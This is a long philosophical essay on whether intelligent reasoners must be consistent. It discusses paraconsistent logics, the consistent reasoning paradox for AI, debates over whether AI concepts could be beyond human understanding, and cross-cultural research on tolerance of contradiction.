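Perlis's proof needs the reasoner to have a complete list of its beliefs. Perlis was repairing an argument by David Israel, who had suggested that anyone who believes "some of my beliefs are false" is already inconsistent. Without a complete list, a thinker who believes this has not specified which beliefs it means, so it need not be inconsistent. The contradiction in the proof comes from combining a good memory with an honest view of one's own reliability. A reasoner that lacked either could avoid the contradiction, but would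 hardly be more intelligent as a result. Forgetting may keep a reasoner consistent, but the reasoner will not learn much from its mistakes. Perlis describes one that concludes that Tweety can fly, learns that Tweety is an ostrich and then has no idea why it ever thought Tweety could fly.

Perlis thinks that contradictions can be harmful. He counts something as a belief if the thinker is willing to treat it as true when planning, as when people walk to where they parked without considering that the car might be gone. He thinks that people rarely tolerate a direct contradiction within a single plan. For example, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Someone could sensibly weigh the evidence on each side, but not plan a conversation with Nixon on the assumption that he both is and isn't a pacifist. Perlis thinks that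 much of a contradiction's value comes from prompting a thinker who notices it to repair its beliefs.

Many philosophers reply that the historian's beliefs do not conflict, because belief comes in degrees. She is 99% sure of each claim and 95% sure that at least one is false, and these numbers obey the rules of probability. But keeping degrees of belief consistent is no easier for a finite mind. Unless she assumed that the claims were independent, or related in some other simple way, she would need a probability for each of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of true and false claims. She would also have to be certain of every logical truth, which a logical inductor achieves only in the limit.

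The reply also has trouble accounting for plain belief. People assert things, make promises and plan their days without attaching a probability to each statement. If believing something means being at least 95% sure of it, the historian believes all 301 statements and is inconsistent after all. With a threshold of 99%, she believes every claim in the book but not the remark in the preface. Yet if the book had 500 such claims, she should be 99.3% sure that it contained a mistake, and the contradiction would return. Any threshold short of certainty has the same problem with a suitable book. A philosopher can avoid the problem by doing without plain belief, but then coherence replaces logical consistency as the requirement on minds.

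### How to contain a contradiction

The rule of explosion seems to make even one contradiction fatal. Suppose a museum's database contains both "the museum is open" and "the museum is not open". Classical logic then permits the following argument:

1. The museum is open.
2. So either the museum is open or pigs can fly.
3. But the museum is not open, so pigs can fly.

The second line follows because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. The third line rules out one part of that statement and keeps the other. Any other sentence could take the place of "pigs can fly". A person would never bother with this argument, but a computer that searches for conclusions might, and its answers to every question would then be worthless.

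In the 1970s the philosopher Nuel Belnap designed a logic for computers that receive information from several people, some of whom may be mistaken. The computer records whether anyone has reported a statement as true and, separately, whether anyone has reported it as false, so each statement has one of four possible values.

| Statement | Reported true? | Reported false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
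| The museum is open | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The café is open | Yes | No | True only |
| The lift is working | No | Yes | False only |
| The shop takes cash | No | No | Neither |

Adding "not" to a statement swaps the two middle columns, so "the museum is not open" also has the value Both. An "or" statement counts as reported true if at least one of its parts does, and as reported false only if both parts do. The computer accepts a statement if its value is either True only or Both.

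The argument for explosion now fails, as we can see by replacing "pigs can fly" with "the shop takes cash". The computer accepts "the museum is open or the shop takes cash" because someone has reported that the museum is open. It also accepts "the museum is not open". But it does not accept "the shop takes cash", which has the value Neither, so the third line does not follow from the earlier lines. The computer can keep giving sensible answers about the café while the staff find out whether the museum is open.

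Belnap's logic has a drawback, because people constantly rely on the kind of inference used in the third line. Someone who knows that her keys are in her coat or her bag, and finds that they are not in her coat, looks in her bag. Belnap's logic cannot guarantee this inference, since the reports about the coat might conflict, but the inference is safe where they don't. From "the lift is working or the café is open" and "the lift is not working", the computer can conclude that the café is open, provided it first checks that nobody disagrees about the lift.

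The philosopher David Lewis used a mistake of his own to describe another way to contain contradictions. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not go on to believe everything, because he never used all three beliefs together. They belonged to separate bodies of belief, each consistent, which guided him in different situations. Philosophers call this fragmentation. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he corrected it.

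Fragmentation also explains why people miss inferences. Cherniak (1983) describes human beliefs as "quilted" into separate subsystems. Years before the discovery of penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear patches in their cultures of bacteria, and that a clear patch meant bacteria were not growing there, but they did not consider that moulds might produce something that kills bacteria. A mind that stores its beliefs this way will sometimes overlook an important connection, but it doesn't have to search its whole memory every time it thinks.

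A defender of consistency could accept all this and require only that each fragment be consistent. That requirement is empty unless there is an independent way to tell the fragments apart, because an observer can always divide contradictory beliefs into consistent groups, if necessary by putting each belief in its own group. Lewis's account of himself is plausible because different situations brought different beliefs into play. It would be similar evidence of fragmentation if a machine's answers depended in some regular way on how a question was worded, but random variation would give no reason to think the machine had fragments. Fragmentation also doesn't explain the historian's inconsistency, because she can think about her whole book and its preface at once.

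### True contradictions

Belnap's values describe reports, so he could agree that the museum itself is either open or not. Priest goes further in *In Contradiction* and proposes that some contradictions are true. His best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, as it says. If it is false, then what it says is true, so the sentence is true. Priest concludes that it is both true and false.

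Other philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion by calling the sentence neither true nor false. But the problem returns with "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, it is not true, which is what the sentence states, so it seems to be true after all. Tarski avoided the problem by not letting a language describe the truth of its own sentences, but English speakers call English sentences true or false all the time. If Priest is right, a person's beliefs can all be true even if they include certain contradictions.

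Critics object that such a thinker can rule nothing out. When most people say that the museum is not open, they rule out that it is open. If a statement and its denial can both be true, asserting the denial no longer rules out the statement. If a critic told Priest that his theory is false, he could agree without giving it up.

Priest answers by distinguishing rejecting a statement from accepting its denial. He accepts both the sentence "This sentence is false" and its denial, so he rejects neither. He does reject the claim that the earth is flat, and he thinks nobody can accept and reject the same claim at once. He thinks true contradictions are unlikely outside special cases, so in everyday life, such as when looking for their keys, people can still treat the denial of a claim as a reason to reject it.

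This meets the objection, but only by bringing back a kind of consistency. Priest needs two attitudes, acceptance and rejection, that exclude each other as truth and falsity do for everyone else. He also needs a way to tell listeners that he rejects a claim, since saying "not" doesn't convey rejection. His position therefore gives good reason to doubt that every thinker must accept the law of non-contradiction, but it supports Leibniz's more modest point that a thinker must treat some options as ruling out others.

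### The consistent reasoning paradox

A more recent argument concerns stability. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call a reasoner consistent if it correctly answers different sentences that describe the same problem, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" Consistency in this sense requires both stability and correctness, so a machine that answered every question with "seven" would be stable but not consistent.

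In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments and wants to finish as soon as possible. The treatments deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, she should have the second treatment alone for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, she can divide the two seconds between the treatments however she likes. The problem is difficult because a question can give a rate indirectly, as a computer program that prints better and better approximations to it. Many programs describe the same number, so the same problem can be stated in many different sentences.

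Suppose both programs print 0.5, then 0.50, then 0.500. The rates might be equal, or they might differ at the billionth decimal place. A reasoner that always answers has to stop reading at some point and choose. Anyone with the reasoner's code can exploit this, roughly by writing a question whose program runs a copy of the reasoner to find which treatment it will choose, then makes the other one slightly faster. In the programming language MATLAB, such a question needs at most 3,300 more characters than the reasoner's code.

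Bastounis and colleagues prove that a program that always answers such questions, however they are worded, will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Paradoxically, if each problem comes in only one fixed wording, some program answers them all correctly. In the example, it can store an answer for the one question in which the rates are equal, and for the others keep reading until the two numbers differ.

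They also prove that no second program can reliably detect the first one's mistakes, and that a program may give a correct answer that nobody can prove. But a program that is allowed to give up can avoid all error. After a set time, it either gives a correct answer with a proof or replies "I don't know". With enough time, it will answer every problem except the one in which the rates are equal, where almost any sensible answer would be right.

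The theorem shows that no program can answer every question of this kind, accept every wording and never be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, that human-like intelligence in a machine "necessarily comes with human-like fallibility". They argue that a machine with general intelligence would pass Turing's test, and that passing requires consistent reasoning. But Turing allowed that a machine might think and still fail his test. To pass, a machine only has to resemble people, who could not reliably tell whether two long programs print the same number. People can also say "I don't know", as Bastounis and colleagues emphasise, and the theorem does not apply to a machine that does the same.

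They also argue that a general intelligence must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a string of zeros ending in 1, however long it was. Finding the last digit of a string is much easier than working out what an equally long program will do, so this doesn't show that people could handle the questions in the theorem. The mistakes may not matter much either. When two treatments work almost equally fast, choosing the slower one barely delays the patient's recovery. The LessWrong summary *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations* also questions whether the result extends beyond mathematical problems.

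The theorem is more useful as an argument against demanding perfection. If intelligence required answering every wording of every question correctly, without ever giving up, no computer program could be intelligent, however fast it ran. The theorem does not rule out requiring a thinker to be mostly stable, or to admit when it doesn't know.

Frosini (2009), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, defends an even bolder thesis, that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory. Frosini proves a version of it for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The proof defines both terms unusually. An entity is intelligent to the extent that it survives changes in its surroundings by adapting to them, and contradictory if it behaves differently at different times in what looks to an observer like the same situation. As an entity adapts in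 more complicated ways, a limited observer will eventually fail to notice the differences that explain its behaviour. Frosini compares this to someone who seems to contradict herself because we cannot follow her reasons for changing her mind. If we understood them, the contradiction would disappear. By this definition, a thinker with perfectly consistent beliefs could be contradictory to one observer and not to another, so the thesis is about how well observers can understand a complicated mind.

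## Whether some intelligence is beyond human understanding

An observer who finds a mind contradictory in Frosini's sense may only need to study it longer. But some philosophers think there could be minds that humans would never understand, however long they studied them. If they are right, an intelligence need not be interpretable by humans, even if it must be interpretable by somebody.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

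In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel attacked the thesis that whatever exists must be something that people like us could conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) explains that the thesis allows for things nobody has thought of yet. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of it falling, but she could learn to. Nagel was attacking the claim that minds roughly as capable as his own could learn to conceive of everything there is.

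Nagel's counterexample was people whose mental age never passes nine. They cannot acquire the concepts needed to understand many mathematical truths, yet those truths exist. He thought that other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, and might understand things we never could.

The example works better in a world where nobody develops past the age of nine. A philosopher there might argue, as Davidson did, that it makes no sense to speak of truths that cannot be put into her language. Such truths would still exist, but she would have no way of finding that out.

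Edward objects that Nagel explains why his view is intuitive but never addresses Davidson's reason for rejecting it, which came from Tarski's work on truth. He compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. He then gives another example, in which a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow. In a shorter version, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow the explanation for two moves but not for four.

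The child knows every word in the explanation, and so has the concepts it uses, but still can't follow it. Similarly, a superior being's discoveries might all have English translations that no English speaker could understand. Davidson could therefore accept that some things are beyond human understanding while denying that any truth is untranslatable. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't guarantee that humans could understand every mind.

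The philosopher Colin McGinn reached a conclusion like Nagel's by thinking about evolution. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Human minds also evolved, and McGinn saw no reason why their abilities should be enough to understand every truth. His main example was the link between brain and consciousness. People know consciousness by introspection and the brain by observation, and he thought neither could give them the concept of whatever connects the two. The connection might be ordinary, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

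McGinn's general point about evolved minds is hard to dispute, but the inference from rats to people is weaker. Rats cannot write down a failed idea, criticise it and pass on a better one. If that ability determines whether a mind can overcome its limits, the limits of rats are poor evidence about ours.

### Contents that no human has

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI system's outputs might have meanings that no human word or thought has. They imagine a community where people have started to die younger. Researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records into an AI system, which identifies a crucial factor and points to examples of it: some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, in which case doctors need only name it.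 But it might cut across categories like "disease" and "violence" so awkwardly that nobody could work out what sort of thing to look for.

In that example people at least know that the system has found a category, and they might learn to recognise it from enough instances. In Cappelen and Dever's second example, a system that makes maps is free to improve its own methods and gradually starts to combine distances, times and political relationships in one diagram. Eventually people might not even recognise the result as a map, or as a representation of anything.

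An AI system that writes in English might still be beyond human understanding. If it prints "Lucie is high risk", it may not mean what a bank clerk would mean by those words. Some philosophers think human words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, and others think they get it from a chain of uses that leads back to the thing named. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's words might get their meaning in some other way. The meaning of GPT-3's words, for example, might depend on how the web archive Common Crawl collected the text that the language model learned from.

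Quine or Davidson might reply that an interpreter can always find some translation, but Cappelen and Dever doubt it. An interpreter might see that a system was sorting objects intelligently but have no categories that matched the system's. Davidson's method also begins with a speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI system might have neither.

This raises the question of why anyone should think such a system means anything. Cappelen and Dever discuss a man who claims that the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says, and that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. They accept that anyone who proposes a new source of meaning has to explain why it is one, and they suggest looking at what meanings are for. Suppose a system that guides the economy has internal states that correspond to probabilities of strategies in simulated games. If treating the states as representing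 those probabilities helps people judge how well the system is doing its job, that is a reason to say they do represent them.

That is a reasonable answer, but it makes completely alien content hard to establish. An observer who knows this much about the economic system already understands part of what its states mean. If she knew nothing about what the states were for, she would have no more reason to attribute meaning to the system than to the rock. Cappelen and Dever's argument is therefore more convincing for partly alien content.

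Cappelen and Dever also think people could communicate with such a system. One way is to find a human content that has a similar function. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean quite the same thing, but a listener who takes one for the other will understand well enough. Another way is to adopt the system's concept under a new word, such as "gloobish". If "gloobish" means only "whatever makes the machine's red light flash", people have a label for the concept but don't understand it. To understand it, they would have to use the word as the machine uses its own category, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure what that would take.

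Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, look for evidence in a 2023 experiment. Bills and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to describe what activates each of several hundred thousand neurons, the small units of a neural network, in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to the word "police". Another was best described as relating to truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the neurons had a description that fitted much of their behaviour.

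Bills and colleagues considered alien concepts as a possible explanation, and Cappelen and Dever treat the result as a hint of them. The result is weak evidence because one neuron can help represent several ordinary concepts, just as the letter "s" appears in many unrelated words. Researchers have since found patterns spread over many neurons that are easier to interpret. The experiment also tested what GPT-4 could describe, which may differ from what a person could learn to understand.

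### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea that any intelligence could be permanently beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he discusses the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be too much for human brains, as quantum theory is for a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the limit is speed or memory, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If the limit is supposed to be one that no tool could overcome, he thinks the claim amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

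Deutsch bases this on a comparison with computers. A machine that can only add cannot play chess, but a computer that has a few basic operations and can combine them freely can run any program that any other ordinary computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold. Anyone who can create new explanations is a "universal explainer" and can in principle understand whatever any other explainer understands. In his view, chimpanzees and rats are below the threshold, so their limits are not evidence about ours.

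*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) makes the related argument that if human minds can carry out every possible computation, as many researchers since Turing have suggested, learning cannot widen the range of concepts they can represent. A child who learns the concept of a fox would be finding a concept her mind could always have constructed, not becoming able to represent something new, as many people assume. If that is right, and AI systems are computers, they cannot have concepts that human minds are in principle unable to represent.

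In a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter objects that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no person has. Some theories may be too big for a human head, in which case the limit on memory also limits what people can think. Another commenter argues that with an endless notebook and endless time, he could probably calculate an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still not understand the result. A further objection is that if a person needs a pencil to do the work, perhaps the person and pencil understand together, rather than the person alone.

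The objection about calculation is the most damaging. Someone who had the program of an alien mind could in principle carry out its steps by hand, as Turing could have done with his small program on the Manchester computer. She would then know what the mind does next without knowing why. The theorem about computers shows only that she could follow the steps. Deutsch also needs the claim that whoever can create explanations can grasp them all, which nobody has proved. McGinn's view doesn't require anything supernatural, because he thinks the truths closed to us have explanations that other minds might understand.

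Deutsch and Nagel also disagree about whether the nine-year-olds could learn general relativity. Nagel says they never could. Deutsch has to say that they could, with enough time, notes and interest, if they can create explanations.

### Few alien concepts, or none

People who study neural networks need something like Deutsch's view to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss the attempt to explain a network by finding the internal steps that cause its outputs. A machine may understand concepts that its human interpreter does not, though a person might still learn many of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a concept alien if it is "effectively untranslatable into Human-concept terms".

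They conjecture that general intelligences based on artificial neural networks have "few, or no, alien concepts" that are both vital to the model's behaviour and not understandable by humans. The conjecture could therefore still hold if a network had many concepts that humans cannot understand, provided those concepts had little effect on its behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the idea as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which concerns intelligences that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence. The weak version holds that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Even the strong version allows people time, good explanations and tools to help with memory.

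They don't argue that either version is true, but invite others to prove or refute each. Doing so first requires a definition of an explanatory complexity class. The principle would be true by definition if the class contained only minds that humans can understand, while Nagel's superior beings would directly challenge it if the class contained every possible mind. The word "effectively" in the definition of an alien concept also needs explaining. A concept whose shortest human definition ran to a billion pages would be untranslatable in practice, even if every sentence were clear.

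### Counting the states of a mind

Some writers have tried to prove that humans cannot understand every mind. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats a mind as a computer program and argues that there are infinitely many minds. If a mind has a favourite number, a copy can be made whose favourite number is one higher, and repeating this produces new minds without end. Each mind is finite, but some will have far more possible states than a human mind.

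Yampolskiy then applies the pigeonhole principle. If eleven pigeons share ten holes, at least two must be in the same hole. Similarly, if another mind has more possible states than a human mind, a person cannot have a separate mental state for each of them. She would have to represent at least two in the same way, so she could not tell them apart. He concludes that she could never fully understand that mind.

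The counting is correct, but understanding something does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. However many states a human brain has, a mileage counter with enough digits has more, and anyone who can count understands how it works. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch points out that nobody could memorise all the recorded positions of the planets, yet many astronomers understand how planets move. They know a theory from which they can work out any position they need.

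Yampolskiy's own method of making new minds provides another counterexample. Suppose someone copied your neighbour's mind and gave the copy a favourite number too long for any human to memorise. The copy would need extra memory for the number, so it could have more possible states than you do. You would never know the whole number, but you would understand the copy about as well as you understand your neighbour. In the same paper, Yampolskiy says that one mind can understand another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy. Such prediction doesn't require listing all of the other mind's states.

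In a later paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that for some decisions of an advanced AI system, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a system that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every number in the network would be useless to her. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others, without which the decision might have been different.

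Yampolskiy argues that it is sometimes impossible to give an explanation of a system that is shorter than the system and loses nothing. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true for strings of any length, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits.

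This proves that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that trained networks resemble them. Most long strings look random, whereas engineers train a network to find patterns that also hold in new cases. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a network can do this only because the world has regularities, and regularities make a shorter description possible. A network that had memorised random answers might have no short explanation, but there would be little to understand about it beyond the list of answers.

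Compression isn't enough for understanding, however. A compressed file is shorter than the original but usually harder to read. The shortest exact description of a useful network might also be extremely long, since the network may have learned millions of separate facts as well as general patterns.

Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy is also too strict. A doctor can explain a fever without describing every molecule in the patient's body. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". The right precision depends on the purpose. If two facts about mortgage applicants predicted nearly all of the system's decisions, an explanation based on them would help most applicants, but a regulator checking for rare, serious mistakes would need a more precise one.

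Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof in a given system of axioms. If decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, he argues, some decisions will have no explanation. But a proof shows that a statement is true, while an explanation of a decision says how the system came to make it. Any decision that a computer has made is the result of a finite series of steps, and someone could record them all. The record might be far too long to read, but it would exist, unlike the missing proofs in Gödel's theorem.

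### What is too long to take in

Some simple arithmetic shows how serious the problem of length is. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for fifty years would read

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 50 ≈ 2.2 billion words.

Large AI models have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and some have more. If each number took as long to read as one word, reading a model with 500 billion of them would take about 230 lifetimes of reading, so nobody will ever understand a large model by reading it through.

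Biologists also don't learn how cells work by reading the human genome's roughly three billion letters one at a time, which would take almost seventy years at the same speed. They understand much of what the genome does because they have found genes, the proteins that genes code for and rules that apply to many genes at once. They still don't understand large parts of it. We therefore can't infer from a system's size how long a good explanation of it would be.

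A shared explanation may also be possible when no single person could follow all of it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a list of well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Mathematicians understand why checking the list is enough, but nobody has worked through every case in their head. Deutsch can count this as human understanding aided by a tool, but the LessWrong commenter who asked about the pencil would say that no human fully understands the proof.

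Extra time and paper help someone who has lost track of a long explanation, but they do much less for someone who lacks a concept. A person who has never met the idea of a limit will not learn it just by rereading a calculus proof more slowly. She needs examples, a teacher and practice, and Deutsch and Nagel disagree about whether these would always work in the end. Edward's child is a harder case, because he knows all the concepts and can see the moves on a board but still can't put them together. Practice might help him too, since chess players learn to see several moves as one plan. If it didn't, even a short explanation in familiar words could be beyond him.

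### What could count as evidence

The two sides are closer than they appear. Yampolskiy grants that people might be able to understand a superintelligent machine in theory, given infinite time, and Deutsch grants that people would need tools. They disagree about whether time and tools can always produce understanding, or whether there is a limit to what each kind of mind can understand.

Suppose researchers found a concept that strongly affected an AI system's behaviour but that nobody could describe. If people could learn to apply it correctly to new cases and explain why it worked, that would support Deutsch, especially if this kept happening with more capable systems. Chess grandmasters have already learned some concepts taken from a chess program. If people kept failing while other AI systems quickly learned the concept from the same examples, that would support Nagel and McGinn. Their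 failure would be stronger evidence if people had plenty of time, could write everything down and understood each step on its own.

No single result would settle the question. If people failed to understand a system, Deutsch could say that nobody had found the right explanation yet. Nagel could accept a success and still say that the next concept might be out of reach. A trend would be more informative, and researchers could look for one by measuring how much of each new system's behaviour people can explain, using the same standard and similar effort each time. If the share fell steadily as systems became more capable, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's weak principle would look doubtful, even if nobody identified a particular alien concept.

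Differences between human learners could provide evidence without any AI system. If Deutsch is right, slower learners who stay interested and have good notes should eventually understand what faster learners do. If Nagel is right, some will stop improving no matter how much teaching they get. If some learners remained stuck after many changes of teaching method, that would count against Deutsch, though he could still blame the teaching.

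## Whether consistency is peculiar to humans

Minsky thought that humans are plainly not good at being consistent, and few psychologists would disagree. This counts against the idea that consistency is a special talent of human minds. A better argument that consistency is an artefact of human reasoning would start from people's demand for it. People often contradict themselves, but they object when others do it and are embarrassed when caught.

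If the demand for consistency comes from arguing, it should be weaker in cultures that care less about winning arguments, and animals without language should have little use for consistency.

### A demand that comes from arguing

Mercier and Sperber's (2011) argumentative theory of reasoning, set out in *Why do humans reason?*, would explain such a demand. They claim that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge whether to be persuaded. They distinguish reasoning, which means considering a conclusion together with the reasons for it, from inference, which means drawing any new information from old. They think every cognitive system makes inferences, usually without awareness, but they know of no evidence of reasoning in animals or in children too young to speak.

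On their account, people demand consistency because they risk being misled. They depend on what others tell them, but speakers can lie or make mistakes. A listener can protect himself by asking how far he trusts the speaker and by checking whether the message is consistent with what he already believes. Suppose Ben thinks the bridge into town is open, and Ana tells him it is closed. If he doesn't trust her, he will probably ignore her. But Ana can point to things he can see for himself, such as the empty road and the buses turning round. Once he accepts those, he will find it harder to deny that the bridge is closed than to admit it. On this theory, an argument works by making continued disagreement inconsistent, or at least awkward.

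The theory predicts that people will judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, because a speaker who wants to win has little reason to look for flaws in her own argument. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, and then to judge justifications presented as other people's. One of these was actually the participant's own. More than half of the participants who did not recognise it rejected it.

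People should also reason better when they have someone to argue with. About 10% of people solve the standard version of Wason's card problem alone, and offering them money for the right answer generally doesn't help. But Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which groups reached 80%. In the transcripts, most members changed their minds only after others had thoroughly convinced them, so they were not just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest.

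Evans (2011) grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but replies in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* that people then came to use it for reflection and important decisions. A hiker who notices that her map conflicts with her memory of the path has good reason to stop, even with nobody to persuade. If Evans is right, a demand for consistency that began in argument could still be useful to a thinker who never argues.

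The theory also gives little support to the idea that arguing created the concern for consistency. Ana can persuade Ben only because he already tries to fit new information to old. Argument may have made this habit stricter and extended it to things people said years ago, but some form of it had to come first. Checking for contradictions protects Ben because two contradictory messages about a bridge cannot both be true. An owl has much the same problem when it sees a mouse in one place and hears it in another.

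### Contradiction in China and the West

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, Peng and Nisbett (1999) proposed that the demand for consistency varies between cultures. They thought that Westerners who meet an apparent contradiction try to decide which side is right, while Chinese people look for some truth in both. They called the Chinese response dialectical and tested for it in five studies.

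The first study compared 70 white American and 41 Taiwanese students at the University of Michigan. The Americans preferred American proverbs without contradictions, and the Taiwanese students preferred Chinese proverbs with them. Proverbs such as "Too humble is half proud" counted as contradictory. Another 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students took part in the next three studies. The Chinese students liked contradictory Yiddish proverbs more than the Americans did. When asked about a conflict of values between mothers and daughters, 72% of the Chinese students saw fault on both sides and suggested a compromise, compared with 26% of the Americans.

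These students also chose between pairs of arguments. Both arguments in one pair were against Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo's argument was that this view leads to a contradiction. A heavy object resting on a light one should fall faster than the heavy object alone, because together they weigh more, but also slower, because the light object acts as a brake. The other argument, based on context, was only that Aristotle had ignored surroundings such as wind. Over two such pairs, with two questions on each, the Chinese students chose the argument from context an average of 2.22 times out of four, and the Americans 1.56 times.

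Peng and Nisbett's last study came closest to testing how people handle conflicting beliefs. They gave 102 Michigan students and 136 students at Beijing University short reports of research on five topics. Some students read one finding on each topic, and others read two that seemed to conflict. All rated how strongly they believed each finding on a scale from 1 to 9. Americans who read both findings believed the more plausible one more strongly than Americans who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible one less and the less plausible one more than those who had read only one.

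These results do not show that Chinese students accept logical contradictions. Peng and Nisbett say that the paired findings "were not true contradictions". In one pair, young adults who felt close to their families had more satisfying social relationships, while adolescents with weaker family ties were more mature. Both could easily be true. But evidence against a claim should not make anyone surer of it, and Peng and Nisbett point out that both groups made this mistake, the Americans about the stronger claim and the Chinese about the weaker one.

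Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, offers other explanations for the results. Chinese students may have sympathised more with the mothers because their culture stresses respect for parents. In the last study, they may have found the topics less relevant and so judged both findings by the researchers' apparent authority instead of the evidence. Mercier also cites a critic's point about the other pair of arguments, which concerned the existence of God. The argument meant to appeal to people who prefer logic contradicts itself, because it assumes that everything has a cause and concludes that there must be a first cause.

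Chinese writers objected to contradictions long ago. Mercier quotes a story from the third century BCE about a man who said that nothing could penetrate the shields he sold and that his halberds could penetrate anything. Somebody asked what would happen if he used a halberd on one of the shields, and he had no answer. The modern Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, means "spear-shield" and comes from this story. Peng and Nisbett use the same word in their name for the Chinese principle that reality is full of contradictions.

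Later experiments by Mercier's group mostly failed to find the difference. *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context* (Van der Henst and colleagues, 2006) found that Japanese and French participants both gave more weight to their own opinion when someone else contradicted it. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (Mercier, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested rival explanations of two of the 1999 experiments and added a new experiment. Overall, the Chinese and French participants behaved alike. Mercier has a stake in this result because his theory implies that skill in argument is universal. French participants may also differ from American ones.

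Other researchers do find a difference between cultures, but in people's beliefs about the world and themselves. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010) describes a decade of studies that replicated and extended the finding that people differ in how far they see the world as contradictory and changing. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), co-written by Peng, combines 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries, all using a questionnaire about how contradictory and changeable people consider themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest scores. Setionago (2026) notes in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* that most participants were students and some countries supplied only one or a few studies.

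Julie Spencer-Rodgers, who led that research, gives an example of dialectical thinking in UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*: "I love my partner, and sometimes they drive me absolutely crazy." Aristotle would not have objected, because the two feelings arise at different times or concern different aspects of the partner. Cultures seem to differ in how mixed and changeable people expect things to be, but the evidence that they differ in their tolerance of logical inconsistency is much weaker.

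### The witches in the clan

Anthropologists and philosophers have long argued over a more promising example. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s, reported that they believed witchcraft was a substance in the body that sons inherit from their fathers. Because the men of a Zande clan are all related through the male line, it seemed to Evans-Pritchard to follow that if one man is a witch, so is every other man in his clan. The Azande saw the point of this argument but did not accept its conclusion. In practice, they suspected only a witch's close relatives.

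Some readers have taken this as a sign of a different logic. Peter Winch thought the mistake was Evans-Pritchard's, for treating beliefs that guide people through misfortune as a scientific theory and drawing out implications the Azande had no reason to pursue. David Bloor compared the Azande to Europeans who define murder as deliberate killing but do not call a bomber pilot a murderer. When challenged, Europeans distinguish between kinds of killing, and the Azande could make similar distinctions. A convicted witch's relatives might say that he was illegitimate, or that the substance in their own bodies was "cool" and did no harm.

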